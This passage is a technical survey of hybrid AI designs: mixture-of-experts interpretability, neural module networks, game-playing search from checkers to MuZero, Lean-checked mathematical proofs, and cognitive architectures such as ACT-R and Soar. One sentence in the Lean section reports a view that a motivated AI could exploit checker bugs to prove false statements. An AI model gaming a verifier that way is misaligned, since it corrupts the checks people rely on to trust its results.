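A description based on an expert's strongest effects may miss most of what it does. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of simpler features. For each expert, the paper took the 20 features that best predicted its selection and sorted them by meaning into about 50 groups. The 20 features would all fall into one group if the expert had a single topic, and would cover about 17 groups if they were chosen at random. On average, they covered 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in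 OLMoE. One expert, for example, responded both to a type of instruction in the programming language C and to herbs and spices.

Lasy and colleagues also tested descriptions made by Herbst and colleagues' method on a more realistic mix of texts, where the expert was active in only 15% of them. The F1 scores fell to 0.38 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 for OLMoE, while descriptions that listed several topics scored 0.49 and 0.60. The original scores were higher partly because half of the texts in that test were positive examples. When half the texts are positive, a scorer that always answers "active" gets an F1 score of 0.67.

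Sharing an expert between unrelated topics may be efficient, since topics that rarely occur together seldom interfere. Balancing probably contributes too, because a router penalised for uneven use of experts within a small batch of text has to spread even a single topic over many experts. This explanation seems weaker for OLMoE, whose batches of 4 million tokens should cover many topics.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, offer a way to reconcile these results. They measured the individual units inside the experts of six models and selected the most influential 6.25% for each type of text, such as medicine or code. Two samples of the same type shared 58–74% of these units, while samples of different types shared 15–24%. The units for one subject are spread unevenly over experts that also serve other subjects.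 Experts with a disproportionate number of medical units, for instance, tend to receive more medical text.

This also fits *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* (Do, Le and Tran, 2026), which reports that ten models contain domain-specific experts. People can recognise much of what an expert does, but a label such as "the medical expert" would usually be misleading, because an expert that is important for medicine can still do many unrelated things.

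### Assembling a network from a question

*Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) describes a system that answers questions about images by building a different network for each question from reusable modules. An ordinary grammar parser analyses the question, and fixed rules turn the result into a *layout*, which specifies the modules and their connections.

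Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering*, gave the modules more descriptive names. "Find" marks the parts of the image that match a word. "Relate" moves the marks according to a relation, "and" keeps what two sets of marks have in common, "describe" names a property of the marked area, and "exists" tells whether anything is marked. With these names, the question "Is there a red shape above a circle?" becomes

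exists(and(find[red], relate[above](find[circle]))).

Suppose the image has four positions. The modules might produce these scores, where a high score marks a position:

| Position | Contents | find[red] | find[circle] | relate[above] | and |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | Red square | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Top right | Blue triangle | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Bottom left | Green circle | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
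| Bottom right | Red triangle | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

The relate module takes the scores for "circle" and shifts the high one from the bottom left to the top left. The "and" module multiplies this column by the scores for "red". The highest product is 0.81, so the exists module outputs yes. The red triangle doesn't count because there is no circle below it.

The module find[red] learns its function from questions and answers, in joint training with all the other modules. Its name only ensures that the system uses the same weights wherever "red" appears in a question. If it marked blue things, many different layouts would give wrong answers, and backpropagation would correct it. However, as with the learned predicates in a logic program, correct answers don't guarantee that every module has the intended meaning.

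The module network was right 90.6% of the time on 244 yes-or-no questions about images of coloured shapes. A conventional network got 65.3%, barely more than the 63.0% from always giving the more common answer. The module network did just as well on questions that needed six modules after training only on shorter ones.

The results on photographs were much weaker. The module network alone scored 42.7%, less than the 48.8% of a network given only the question. Combining it with a network that processed the whole question raised the score to 54.8%, one point above the best earlier system. Many of the questions were simple, so there was little to gain from a complex layout, and the parser often parsed the harder ones incorrectly. *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (2017) found similar failures on CLEVR, a set of complicated questions about computer-generated scenes. For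 "What material is the big purple cylinder?", the parser produced no layout fragment that mentioned the cylinder.

Researchers therefore began to train systems to choose the layout too. The 2016 system chose among several candidate layouts from the parser. This choice is a discrete step without a usable derivative, so Andreas and colleagues trained the system to make it by trial and error. The system picked a layout at random according to its current probabilities, then made that choice more or less likely depending on how much probability the resulting network gave to the correct answer. In *Learning to Reason* (2017), a recurrent network (one that reads and writes sequences step by step) predicts the whole layout.

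### The neuro-symbolic concept learner

In 2019 Jiayuan Mao and colleagues presented the neuro-symbolic concept learner, which replaces most of the neural modules with a fixed program. A pre-trained detector finds the objects in an image, and a learned parser turns the question into a series of operations such as "filter" and "count". Ordinary code then applies the operations to the objects. It estimates how likely an object is to be red by comparing the object's vector with a learned vector for "red". The vectors and the parser are learned from questions and answers alone, starting with simple questions.

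The concept learner answered 98.9% of CLEVR questions correctly. Some networks without a fixed program did about as well after training on all 70,000 images. With a tenth of the images, the concept learner scored about 99%, while MAC, a strong general-purpose network, scored below 70%. The concept learner needed much less data, but its designers had supplied a detector for these objects and a list of operations that suits CLEVR's artificial questions. There is no such list for open-ended questions about photographs, and more recent systems have a language model write the program and call vision tools.

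### New combinations of familiar objects

The main argument for modules is that they should work in combinations that never appeared in training. Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Systematic Generalization* with the SQOOP dataset. Each image contains five letters or digits, and each question asks whether one character is left of, right of, above or below another. With 36 characters there are 5,040 possible questions. In the hardest version, the training questions pair each first character with only one second character. The system learns from 144 questions, with many images for each, and has to answer the other 4,896.

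Every module network in the test used three modules, one for each character and one for the relation. In a tree-shaped layout, the two character modules process the image separately, and the relation module combines their outputs. In a chain, the first character module passes its output to the second, which passes its output to the relation module.

The tree solved every version of the test, but the chain failed the hardest one. A chain can probably learn a shortcut, because its second module receives information about the first character and can adapt to the pairs that occur in training. The tree keeps the two characters apart until the last step. The connections between modules therefore have to suit the task.

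Among the general-purpose networks, MAC had an average error rate of 13.7% on the hardest version, and FiLM had an error rate of 34.7%. MAC's results varied widely between runs. In 3 of 15 runs, its error rate was only about 0.5%, and in those runs different parts of the network had come to focus on different characters. A general-purpose network can therefore find a suitable division by itself, but it doesn't do so reliably.

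Bahdanau and colleagues also let training determine whether to use the tree or the chain, and it often didn't arrive at the tree. In another version they fixed the tree but let training determine which words each module should handle, and the modules often ended up responding to a blend of words. This is understandable, since a division that helps only on new pairs has little advantage on the training questions.

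*How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (2021) repeated the comparison and again found that tree-shaped module networks generalise better than MAC and FiLM. It notes that the comparison is not direct, because the researchers give the module networks the ideal layout. Both studies show how much a correct division helps, but a system for everyday questions would still have to find one.

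### Whether training finds the right division

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, studied this problem with artificial data for which they knew the right division. Each example comes with a label for one of several rules, such as a particular weighted sum of two numbers, and the system has to apply that rule. There are as many modules as rules, so ideally each module would learn one rule. They compared four designs:

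| Design | How the system assigns examples to modules |
|---|---|
| Monolithic | One large network handles everything |
| Modular | Learned, using the rule label and the numbers |
| Modular-op | Learned, using only the rule label |
| GT-Modular | Fixed in advance, one module per rule |

The fixed assignment helped a lot when there were many rules but little when there were few. The ordinary modular system, which is close to a mixture of experts, did only slightly better than the single network. It often chose modules using the wrong information or divided the rules badly among them. In one example, one module never became active while another handled two rules.

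The tasks were very simple and the systems received an unlimited supply of new examples, so the study doesn't show whether modules reduce the amount of data needed, which was the clearest benefit of built-in structure in logic programs. It suggests that much of the potential benefit of modules depends on how the work is divided among them, and that end-to-end training often fails to find the right division.

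Developers who know how they want to divide a model's work can impose that division by training the parts separately. After the initial training of V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, each with its own data and rewards. It then trained a single model to imitate all of them. The areas DeepSeek chose shaped the training, but the finished model has no separate module for any of them, and in most layers its learned router still assigns tokens to experts.

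## Search procedures guided by learned evaluations

A program that plays chess or proves theorems usually has to try many possibilities before choosing one. In one common kind of hybrid, a fixed procedure searches the possibilities, and learned functions estimate which are promising. The Viterbi search in a speech recogniser can keep only one path per state and still be guaranteed to find the best one. Chess has far too many positions for that, so a chess program must leave most continuations unexamined, and its strength depends on how well it chooses which ones to examine.

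### From checkers to backgammon

Arthur Samuel's checkers program, written at IBM in the 1950s, tried each legal move, then each reply, and so on for several moves. It scored the position at the end of each line with a weighted sum, w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …, in which each f is a feature such as the difference in the number of pieces. It then used a procedure called *minimax* to pass the scores back to the current position, taking the highest score where it was to move and the lowest where the opponent was.

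Samuel chose the features but did not set all the weights by hand. The program compared the score it gave a position directly with the score that lookahead returned, and adjusted the weights to bring the direct score closer to the lookahead score. Samuel (1959) reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that after 8 or 10 hours of play, such a program could play better than the person who wrote it. The 1967 sequel, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, added *alpha-beta pruning*, which skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move. If one move guarantees a score of 5 and the first reply to another move limits the score to 3, the program can ignore the other replies to that move. The 1967 program still could not beat checkers masters.

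Deep lookahead is impractical in backgammon, because the dice create several hundred continuations per turn, compared with 30 to 40 in chess. A good evaluation therefore matters more. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, described a neural network that learned one by playing against itself. His earlier program, Neurogammon, had learned from recorded expert games, and TD-Gammon did without them. It chose the move that led to the best estimated outcome, and changed its weights by

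Δw = α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) Σₖ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Yₖ,

where Yₜ is the estimated outcome at turn t, ∇Yₖ is the gradient of an estimate with respect to the weights, and the sum covers all turns up to t. The constant α sets the size of the step, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far back a correction reaches. If the estimated chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.5 in one turn, training lowers the estimate for the earlier position, and lowers those before it by shrinking amounts. At the end of the game, the actual result takes the place of Yₜ₊₁.

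After 200,000 games, a TD-Gammon network that received only the number of pieces at each point on the board played about as well as Neurogammon, which used hand-made features and learned from expert examples. But the strongest versions of TD-Gammon added hand-made features, and from version 2.0 they also searched two steps ahead. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session against Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point.

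### Monte Carlo tree search in AlphaGo

In Go, nobody had managed to write a good evaluation formula. The best programs judged a position by playing fast, partly random games from it to the end and counting the wins. DeepMind's AlphaGo relied less on these playouts because it added two networks. A *policy network*, trained first on human expert moves, gave each move a probability, and a *value network* estimated who would win. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by 4 games to 1.

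Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, had much less design in it. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, list what they removed: the human games, the hand-engineered input features, the playouts, and the separation into two networks. A single network now produces both the move probabilities and the value. The fixed part is *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible continuations through many short simulations. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe each simulation as follows:

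1. Starting from the current position, the search repeatedly follows the move with the highest selection score until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. The network evaluates this position once, giving it a value and giving each of its moves a probability.
3. The search adds the value to the running average of every move it followed on the way, and adds one to each move's count.

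After 1,600 simulations, the program usually plays the move it has tried most often. AlphaZero, the next version, uses essentially the same selection score for a move a in position s:

Q(s,a) + c P(s,a) √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)).

Q(s,a) is the average value of the positions the search has reached through move a from position s. P(s,a) is the probability the network assigned to a before any search. N(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried a in s, N(s) is the total for all moves in s, and c is a constant that controls how much the search explores.

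Suppose a position has two legal moves, c is 1, and values run from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win. After 100 simulations the statistics might be:

| Move | Q | P | Times tried | Second term | Selection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.6 | 81 | 0.6 × 10 / 82 = 0.073 | 0.673 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.4 | 19 | 0.4 × 10 / 20 = 0.200 | 0.700 |

A has the better average, but the search tries B next because it has examined B much less. If the network rates the new position as lost, B's average falls to 0.475 and its selection score to 0.666. A's score is now 0.674, so the search returns to A.

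The search also supplies the training signal. The program plays against itself, and after each game the network's weights change to reduce

L = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a),

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here z is the result of the game, v is the network's estimate of it, p(a) is the network's probability for a move, and π(a) is based on how often the search tried that move. In the example, π would be 0.81 for A and 0.19 for B after 100 simulations, and training would move the network's 0.6 and 0.4 towards these numbers. A better network then makes the next search stronger. The search does not need to be differentiable, because training treats its output as a fixed target.

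AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training.

### AlphaZero and MuZero

AlphaGo Zero exploited the fact that a Go position keeps its value when the board is rotated or mirrored. AlphaZero used neither this symmetry nor search settings tuned to a particular game. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained it separately for chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. In 100 games against the chess program Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

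When Stockfish played AlphaZero, it used alpha-beta search with an evaluation formula made of hand-crafted features. It examined 70 million positions per second, while AlphaZero examined 80,000. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's Monte Carlo tree search suits a neural network because it averages many evaluations, so their errors tend to cancel out. Alpha-beta search uses minimax, which passes back single extreme values, so the largest error may determine the move.

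AlphaZero's search used the rules of the game to calculate the position after each move, list the legal moves and recognise the end of the game. MuZero replaced all of this with a learned model. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) divides the model into three functions. The first turns the observed board or screen into a vector, the second predicts the next vector and any immediate reward from the current vector and a proposed move, and the third predicts move probabilities and a value from each vector. Training adjusts all three functions together over sequences of five moves. The vectors don't have to describe the board, as long as the predicted rewards, move probabilities and values are accurate.

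MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, slightly surpassed it in Go, and set a record on a collection of 57 Atari games. Its developers still wrote the tree search by hand. They also supplied the legal moves for the current position, but not for those simulated during the search.

### Playing strength with and without search

Removing the search shows how much of a program's strength comes from the network. The table uses Elo ratings, on which a 200-point lead means roughly a 75% chance of winning. The Go and chess ratings are on separate scales. The chess figures come from *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), in which Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, an open project based on AlphaZero.

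| Program | Network alone | Network with search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | 5,185 |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero (chess) | 2,418 | 2,858 |

In the chess tests, the network alone evaluated the position after each legal move and chose the move that led to the best one. Choosing the move with the highest policy probability instead gave lower ratings, 1,777 for AlphaZero and 2,292 for Leela. AlphaGo Zero's network also chose moves this way.

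Ruoss and colleagues tested how well a network could play chess without any search during play. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, which gave 15 billion training examples. A transformer with 270 million parameters learned to predict these estimates, then played the move with the highest prediction. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against humans, which is grandmaster level. It could not have done this by memorising positions, since almost every game soon reaches one that was not in the training data.

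The same network did less well against other programs, scoring 2,299 in the tournament behind the table, while Stockfish scored 2,711 with the time limit used to produce the training data. The study is also weaker evidence against search than "chess without search" suggests, because the training data came from Stockfish, which searches, and took the equivalent of 8,864 days of computation to produce. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), from the Leela project, describes the study as distilling a search algorithm into a network. Leela's later network BT4, which *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) rates at grandmaster level without search, likewise learned from games that Leela played with search.

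Experiments with MuZero tested the effect of search separately in training and in play. In Go, the trained program kept playing better as its search time rose to 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training. In Atari games, extra search helped only slightly, and the network played well with almost no search. Yet when Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a version on Ms. Pac-Man without search, it learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. Search can therefore improve training even where it adds little during play.

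### The dispute over what AlphaZero had built in

The developers of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero described them as learning *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. The psychologist Gary Marcus objected to this description in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He writes cognition as a function f(a, r, k, e), where a is built-in algorithms, r is built-in forms of representation, k is built-in knowledge and e is experience. A true blank slate would have almost none of the first three.

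Marcus points out that DeepMind's programmers built the tree search, the convolutional layers, the rules and the layout of the board into its Go and chess programs. They also decided to exploit symmetry in Go but not in chess, a choice that required knowledge of the games. An earlier DeepMind system for Atari games had no rules and no tree search. Marcus assumes that it would have failed at Go, and infers that the extra structure partly explains the newer programs' superiority. He considers them "a deeply structured hybrid" that shows the power of building in the right things.

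Both DeepMind papers include most of these items in their lists of the game knowledge that the programs used, such as the rules and the match between the network's layout and the board. The lists omit tree search because DeepMind counted only knowledge about a particular game, while Marcus counted anything that had not been learned. Marcus is clearly right by his own definition, and the title "without Human Knowledge" was an overstatement even by DeepMind's.

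Marcus's prediction that DeepMind was unlikely to have the same success if it removed more of the built-in knowledge held up less well, because MuZero was not given the rules and played as well as its predecessor. MuZero also used one algorithm for board games and Atari, although Marcus had expected a broader set of built-in machinery to be necessary. BT4, a transformer that treats the 64 squares as a sequence, showed that convolution was not essential either. Tree search remained through all these changes, at least in training, and it is the part that Marcus emphasised most.

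### Deduction engines and proof checkers at the olympiad

Proving a theorem is also a search through sequences of steps. It involves no opponent, but each step offers far more options than a chess position, and a program needs a way to check whether a step is valid.

AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind presented in January 2024, combines a fixed deduction engine with a language model to prove geometry theorems. The engine applies rules of geometry and algebra until it has listed everything it can derive from a diagram. Many proofs also need an extra point or line, which the engine cannot add. The language model proposes one, and the engine runs again. For example, to prove that a triangle ABC with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C, the model can add the midpoint D of BC. The engine then derives that the three sides of triangle ABD equal those of triangle ACD, so the angles at B and C are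 equal.

The engine alone solved 14 of 30 geometry problems adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main contest for school students. With the language model it solved 25, close to the average of 25.9 for human gold medallists. The developers trained the model on about 100 million proofs, which they produced by generating random diagrams and using the engine to derive theorems from them.

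AlphaProof, from the same company, covers other areas of mathematics by working in Lean, a *proof assistant* that checks every step of a proof written in its own formal language. A network proposes a step. Lean, which fills the role of the rules in chess, either rejects the step or returns what is left to prove. A tree search modelled on AlphaZero's decides which line of proof to pursue. Finished proofs are then used for further training.

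At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and an improved AlphaGeometry solved a fourth. Together they earned 28 of 42 points, a silver medal score one point short of gold. People first had to translate the problems into formal language. Some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

At the 2025 olympiad, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold medal scores without formal proofs. Each solved five of the six problems, for 35 points. They read the problems and wrote the proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit, and human graders checked the results. The startup Harmonic also solved five problems that year, using a system that wrote its proofs in Lean so that software could check them.

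### What proof checkers do in the discoveries of 2026

Olympiad graders can compare a proof with official solutions and read it in minutes or hours. Research results have no official solutions, and their proofs take longer to read. Lean has become more important for these results, mainly for checking finished work.

In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary computer needs. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), a research system running an unreleased Anthropic model had a complete proof on the third day, and the proof checker Lean accepted it. The system later improved the result twice, and Lean also accepted the final version.

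Lean certified the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, but it is unclear whether it also guided the search. A language model that can run programs may call Lean while it works and use the error messages to repair a faulty step. Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, does not know how much PSI's own software contributed compared with the model. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he trusts the proof before having understood it himself because Lean certified it and human experts have read and understood it.

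The proof of the Riemann hypothesis later that month, which Levent Alpöge produced using Anthropic models, depends more heavily on the checker because its 17.4 million lines of Lean are too many for anyone to read. Aaronson notes in *Shtetl-Optimized* that only some of the 372 mathematical results OpenAI released in October came with Lean certificates, and that hardly anyone had understood any of the proofs when they appeared.

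| Result | Did a checker guide the search? | Did it help train the model? | Did it certify the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | Yes | Yes, by generating examples | Yes |
| AlphaProof | Yes | Yes, by approving proofs | Yes |
| OpenAI and Google, 2025 olympiad | No | Undisclosed | No, human graders did |
| Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture | Unclear | Undisclosed | Yes |
| Riemann hypothesis | Unclear | Undisclosed | Yes |
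| OpenAI's 372 results | Unclear | Undisclosed | Some of them |

In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson observes that no AI result with a Lean certificate has had to be retracted so far, while several without one have. Lean, the fixed component, can still fail. Past bugs in it allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and Aaronson thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such weaknesses to prove something false, though there is no sign that this has happened. People also have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended, because Lean checks only that the proof establishes the statement it was given.

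## Fixed control cycles: blackboards and cognitive architectures

Tree search is a fixed loop for one job, choosing the next move or proof step. Some researchers have tried to design a loop for everything a mind does. In each cycle, the system takes in sensory input, retrieves relevant knowledge, chooses an action and carries it out. The loop and the memories and modules it connects make up a *cognitive architecture*. Learning can change the facts, rules and preferences in the memories, but not the loop.

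### Hearsay-II and its blackboard

The speech recogniser Hearsay-II, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University finished in 1976, was an early system built around such a loop. It had a vocabulary of 1,011 words and answered spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts. Its 13 specialist programs communicated through a shared data store, the *blackboard*, instead of forming a pipeline.

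As Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues explain in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, the blackboard had separate levels for sound segments, syllables, words, word sequences and phrases. Each specialist had a condition and an action. When the hypotheses on the blackboard met its condition, it could post a new hypothesis or revise an old one. The system repeated three steps:

1. A scheduler gave each waiting job a priority, based on how much the job was likely to help.
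2. The system ran the job with the highest priority.
3. A monitor registered what had changed on the blackboard and added jobs for the specialists that the change concerned.

Hearsay-II could therefore start from the few words it had recognised most confidently, even in the middle of a sentence, and work outwards. Some specialists contained learned parts, such as sound templates and the probabilities linking segments to syllables. Engineers fitted these beforehand to hand-labelled recordings, without using the system's final answers to train them.

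The scheduler helped only where the specialists' ratings were reliable. In one test, the system got 29% of sentences wrong with the scheduler and 48% when it ran all waiting jobs in no particular order. Flexible scheduling did harm at the lower levels. The program that proposed words found only about 75% of those spoken and often rated wrong words above the right ones. The final version therefore worked through segments, syllables and words in a fixed order, much like a pipeline.

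Harpy, a rival system from the same university, did better than Hearsay-II. It combined the grammar, vocabulary and pronunciations into one network of 15,000 nodes and ran a beam search through it. Harpy misunderstood 5% of sentences and Hearsay-II 9%, though the difference is uncertain because Hearsay-II's test had only 22 sentences. Harpy also needed only about a third of the computation. Erman and colleagues attributed Harpy's accuracy to a wider search, better rules for how words run together, and more tuning. They conceded that a blackboard's flexibility may be unnecessary once a good specific method exists. Speech recognition later moved towards Harpy's approach of a simple search through a large network of states.

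### How much of the Society of Mind was built

Minsky's book *The Society of Mind* (1986) proposed a much larger collection of specialists. The theory grew out of work on a robot that copied towers of children's blocks, a task for which Minsky and Papert found that no single method was enough. In this theory, a mind consists of "agents", each about as simple as a small piece of a computer program. The most common kind is the K-line, which switches on a set of other agents. After solving a problem, a mind can form a K-line that later reactivates the agents that helped solve it.

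*Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003) found few attempts to implement much of the theory, and most of those it lists borrowed one or two ideas. Pattie Maes wrote a planning system made of simple distributed agents, and Robert Hearn wrote a programming language based on K-lines. A method called derivational analogy solves a new problem by replaying the whole search that solved an old one, including its failures. *Computing commonsense* (Singh, Minsky and Eslick, 2004) described a more ambitious architecture that was still in development.

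One obstacle was that Minsky had presented the mechanisms in fragments and left many details to others. Another was the difficulty of controlling many specialists. Singh pointed out that nobody had built a blackboard system with even hundreds of specialists, because most specialists could not use one another's representations and their results often conflicted. Minsky's answer was to add agents that manage other agents, but a designer would still have to work out what each manager should know.

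### Brooks's layered robots

Rodney Brooks at MIT avoided the problem of shared representations by having no shared store. Robot builders usually divided the work into a sequence of stages (sensing, mapping, planning and acting), so the robot could do nothing until every stage worked. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) instead builds the control system in layers, each of which adds a complete behaviour. Layer 0 avoids objects, layer 1 wanders around, and layer 2 heads for distant places that look reachable.

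Layer 0 treats every sonar echo as a force that pushes the robot away and weakens with the square of the distance. A higher layer can read a lower layer's data and replace some of its signals, which Brooks called *suppression*. The lower layer keeps running, and the designer never changes it once it has been debugged. If the higher layer that makes the robot wander fails to send a command in time, the robot still avoids walls. The layers consist of small processors that exchange messages over fixed connections and share no central model of the world.

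Brooks's robot wandered around laboratories and machine rooms. He listed eight levels of competence, the highest of which included reasoning about how objects behave, but that level was only planned. The 1986 layers were entirely hand-written.

In 1991, Mahadevan and Connell added learning to this design. Their robot had three behaviours: finding a box, pushing it, and freeing itself when stuck. The researchers fixed the behaviours' priorities and when each one took control. The robot learned by trial and error what to do within each behaviour, with a separate reward for each. Over 2,000 steps, it pushed a box for 72, compared with 35 for a robot that learned the whole task as one behaviour. With a second learning method, the figures were 65 and 27.

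The separate rewards probably explain much of this. The undivided learner received a reward only when it was already pushing a box, while the divided one also received rewards for approaching a box and for getting free. Dividing the task made credit assignment easier, but the designers had to know the right subtasks first.

### One cycle of ACT-R

Psychologists wanted a fixed cycle for a different reason, to explain how the parts of the human mind work together. The best-known result is ACT-R, which John Anderson and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon. It has separate modules for vision, hand movements, memory and goals. Each module can do a lot of work in parallel, but it communicates with the rest of the system through a *buffer* that holds only one item, called a chunk.

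*Production rules* coordinate the modules. A production rule is an IF-THEN rule whose IF part describes a pattern in the buffers, and whose THEN part changes the buffers or sends commands to the modules. Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, in *An Integrated Theory of the Mind*, assume that only one rule can fire at a time and that each cycle takes about 50 milliseconds. Suppose a model of a person has to type the sum of 3 and 4:

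1. The goal buffer contains the chunk "add 3 and 4".
2. ACT-R compares its rules with the buffers. Two rules match: "retrieve the answer from memory" and "count up from 3".
3. Each rule has a number called its *utility*. ACT-R adds random noise to both utilities and picks the rule with the higher total, which here is retrieval.
4. The rule fires and sends memory a request for a chunk of the form "3 + 4 = ?".
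5. The memory module searches its chunks in parallel and puts the most active match, "3 + 4 = 7", in the retrieval buffer. If no match is active enough, the retrieval fails.
6. In the next cycle, a rule for typing a retrieved answer matches the buffers and sends a command to the hand module.

The designer fixes this cycle, and learning adjusts the numbers that steer it. When a reward R arrives, the utility U of each rule that fired recently changes by

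U := U + a(R − U),

where a is the learning rate. With U = 5, a = 0.2 and R = 10, the new utility is 5 + 0.2 × 5 = 6. *Introduction to ACT R* gives a version that first subtracts the time between the rule's firing and the reward. If the rule fired 2 seconds earlier, the reward counts as 8 and the utility rises only to 5.6. Rules that lead to a reward quickly therefore gain more than slow ones. The noise in the third step matters too, because without it a rule that starts with a low utility might never get a chance to prove useful.

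Memories strengthen with use and fade with time. The *base-level activation* of a chunk is

B = ln(Σ tⱼ⁻ᵈ),

where tⱼ is the time since the j-th use and d is the rate of decay, usually 0.5. For a chunk last used 4 and 100 seconds ago, B = ln(0.5 + 0.1) = −0.51. If 96 more seconds pass without any use, it falls to ln(0.1 + 0.071) = −1.76. One further use raises it to about 0.16 a second later. The total activation A also includes noise and a bonus for chunks related to the current goal. A chunk with higher activation arrives sooner, after a time of Fe⁻ᴬ, where F is an adjustable constant.

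### Where learning enters in Soar, CLARION and SAL

Allen Newell, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom began Soar in the early 1980s, also at Carnegie Mellon. Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, stresses how similar the two architectures are. In both, learning cannot change the modules or the connections between them. Both learn the utilities of actions from rewards and can combine existing rules into new, faster ones. The main difference is what triggers a new rule.

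Soar learns new rules when it gets stuck. Suppose a simulated robot looking for the kitchen can open the left or the right door and has no rule for choosing. Soar registers an *impasse* and creates a subgoal, in which it applies other rules to determine where each door leads. When the left one turns out to lead to the kitchen, Soar stores a new rule that prefers the left door in this situation. The next time this situation arises, it chooses without an impasse. Soar's developers call this chunking, though it has little to do with ACT-R's chunks.

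ACT-R instead merges pairs of rules that fire one after the other. A merged rule starts with a low utility and has to be relearned many times before it replaces the original pair, while Soar can use a new rule immediately. People usually need practice to learn a skill, and Laird reports that researchers had to slow Soar's learning in the same way to model this closely.

Ron Sun's CLARION gives neural networks a larger role. It has an upper level of explicit rules and a lower level of networks that learn by trial and error which action to take. When an action from the lower level succeeds, CLARION can extract a rule from it, then broaden or narrow the rule depending on later results. The system can therefore learn a skill before it has an explicit rule for it.

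SAL combined two existing architectures, ACT-R and the Leabra family of brain-inspired neural networks. In a demonstration, a Leabra network learned to recognise objects in a video game, and ACT-R's rules used the results to decide where a character should go. Leabra passes its results to ACT-R as symbols, so a wrong decision by ACT-R does not directly change the network's weights.

| System | What learning changes | What triggers a new rule |
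|---|---|---|
| ACT-R | Utilities, activations, facts and rules | Two rules firing in succession |
| Soar | Utilities, activations, facts, past episodes and rules | Resolving an impasse |
| CLARION | Network weights and explicit rules | A successful action by the network |
| SAL | ACT-R's contents and Leabra's network weights | As in ACT-R |

### Spaun's eight tasks

Chris Eliasmith and colleagues at the University of Waterloo modelled the cycle in much finer detail. Their 2012 model, Spaun, has 2.5 million simulated neurons that communicate by brief pulses, as most real neurons do. They arranged these neurons in groups that correspond to brain areas. A visual hierarchy compresses an image of 28 by 28 pixels into a short vector, other groups hold such vectors in working memory, and a model of the basal ganglia (structures deep in the brain) selects the next operation. The motor areas then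 move a simulated arm that writes the answer.

Spaun performs eight tasks without any change to the network between them:

- copying the style of a handwritten digit
- recognising digits
- learning from rewards which of three options is best
- recalling a list
- counting
- answering questions about a list
- working out a pattern from examples and applying it
- solving puzzles like those in the Raven's Matrices intelligence test

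Little of this ability comes from learning. The designers calculated most of the connection weights from the function each group should compute. They trained the visual hierarchy beforehand, and only the reward task changes connections while Spaun runs. Spaun is good evidence that one brain-like layout can support varied tasks, but it does not explain how a brain learns them, and it cannot learn an entirely new task by itself.

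### Reaction times, brain images and free parameters

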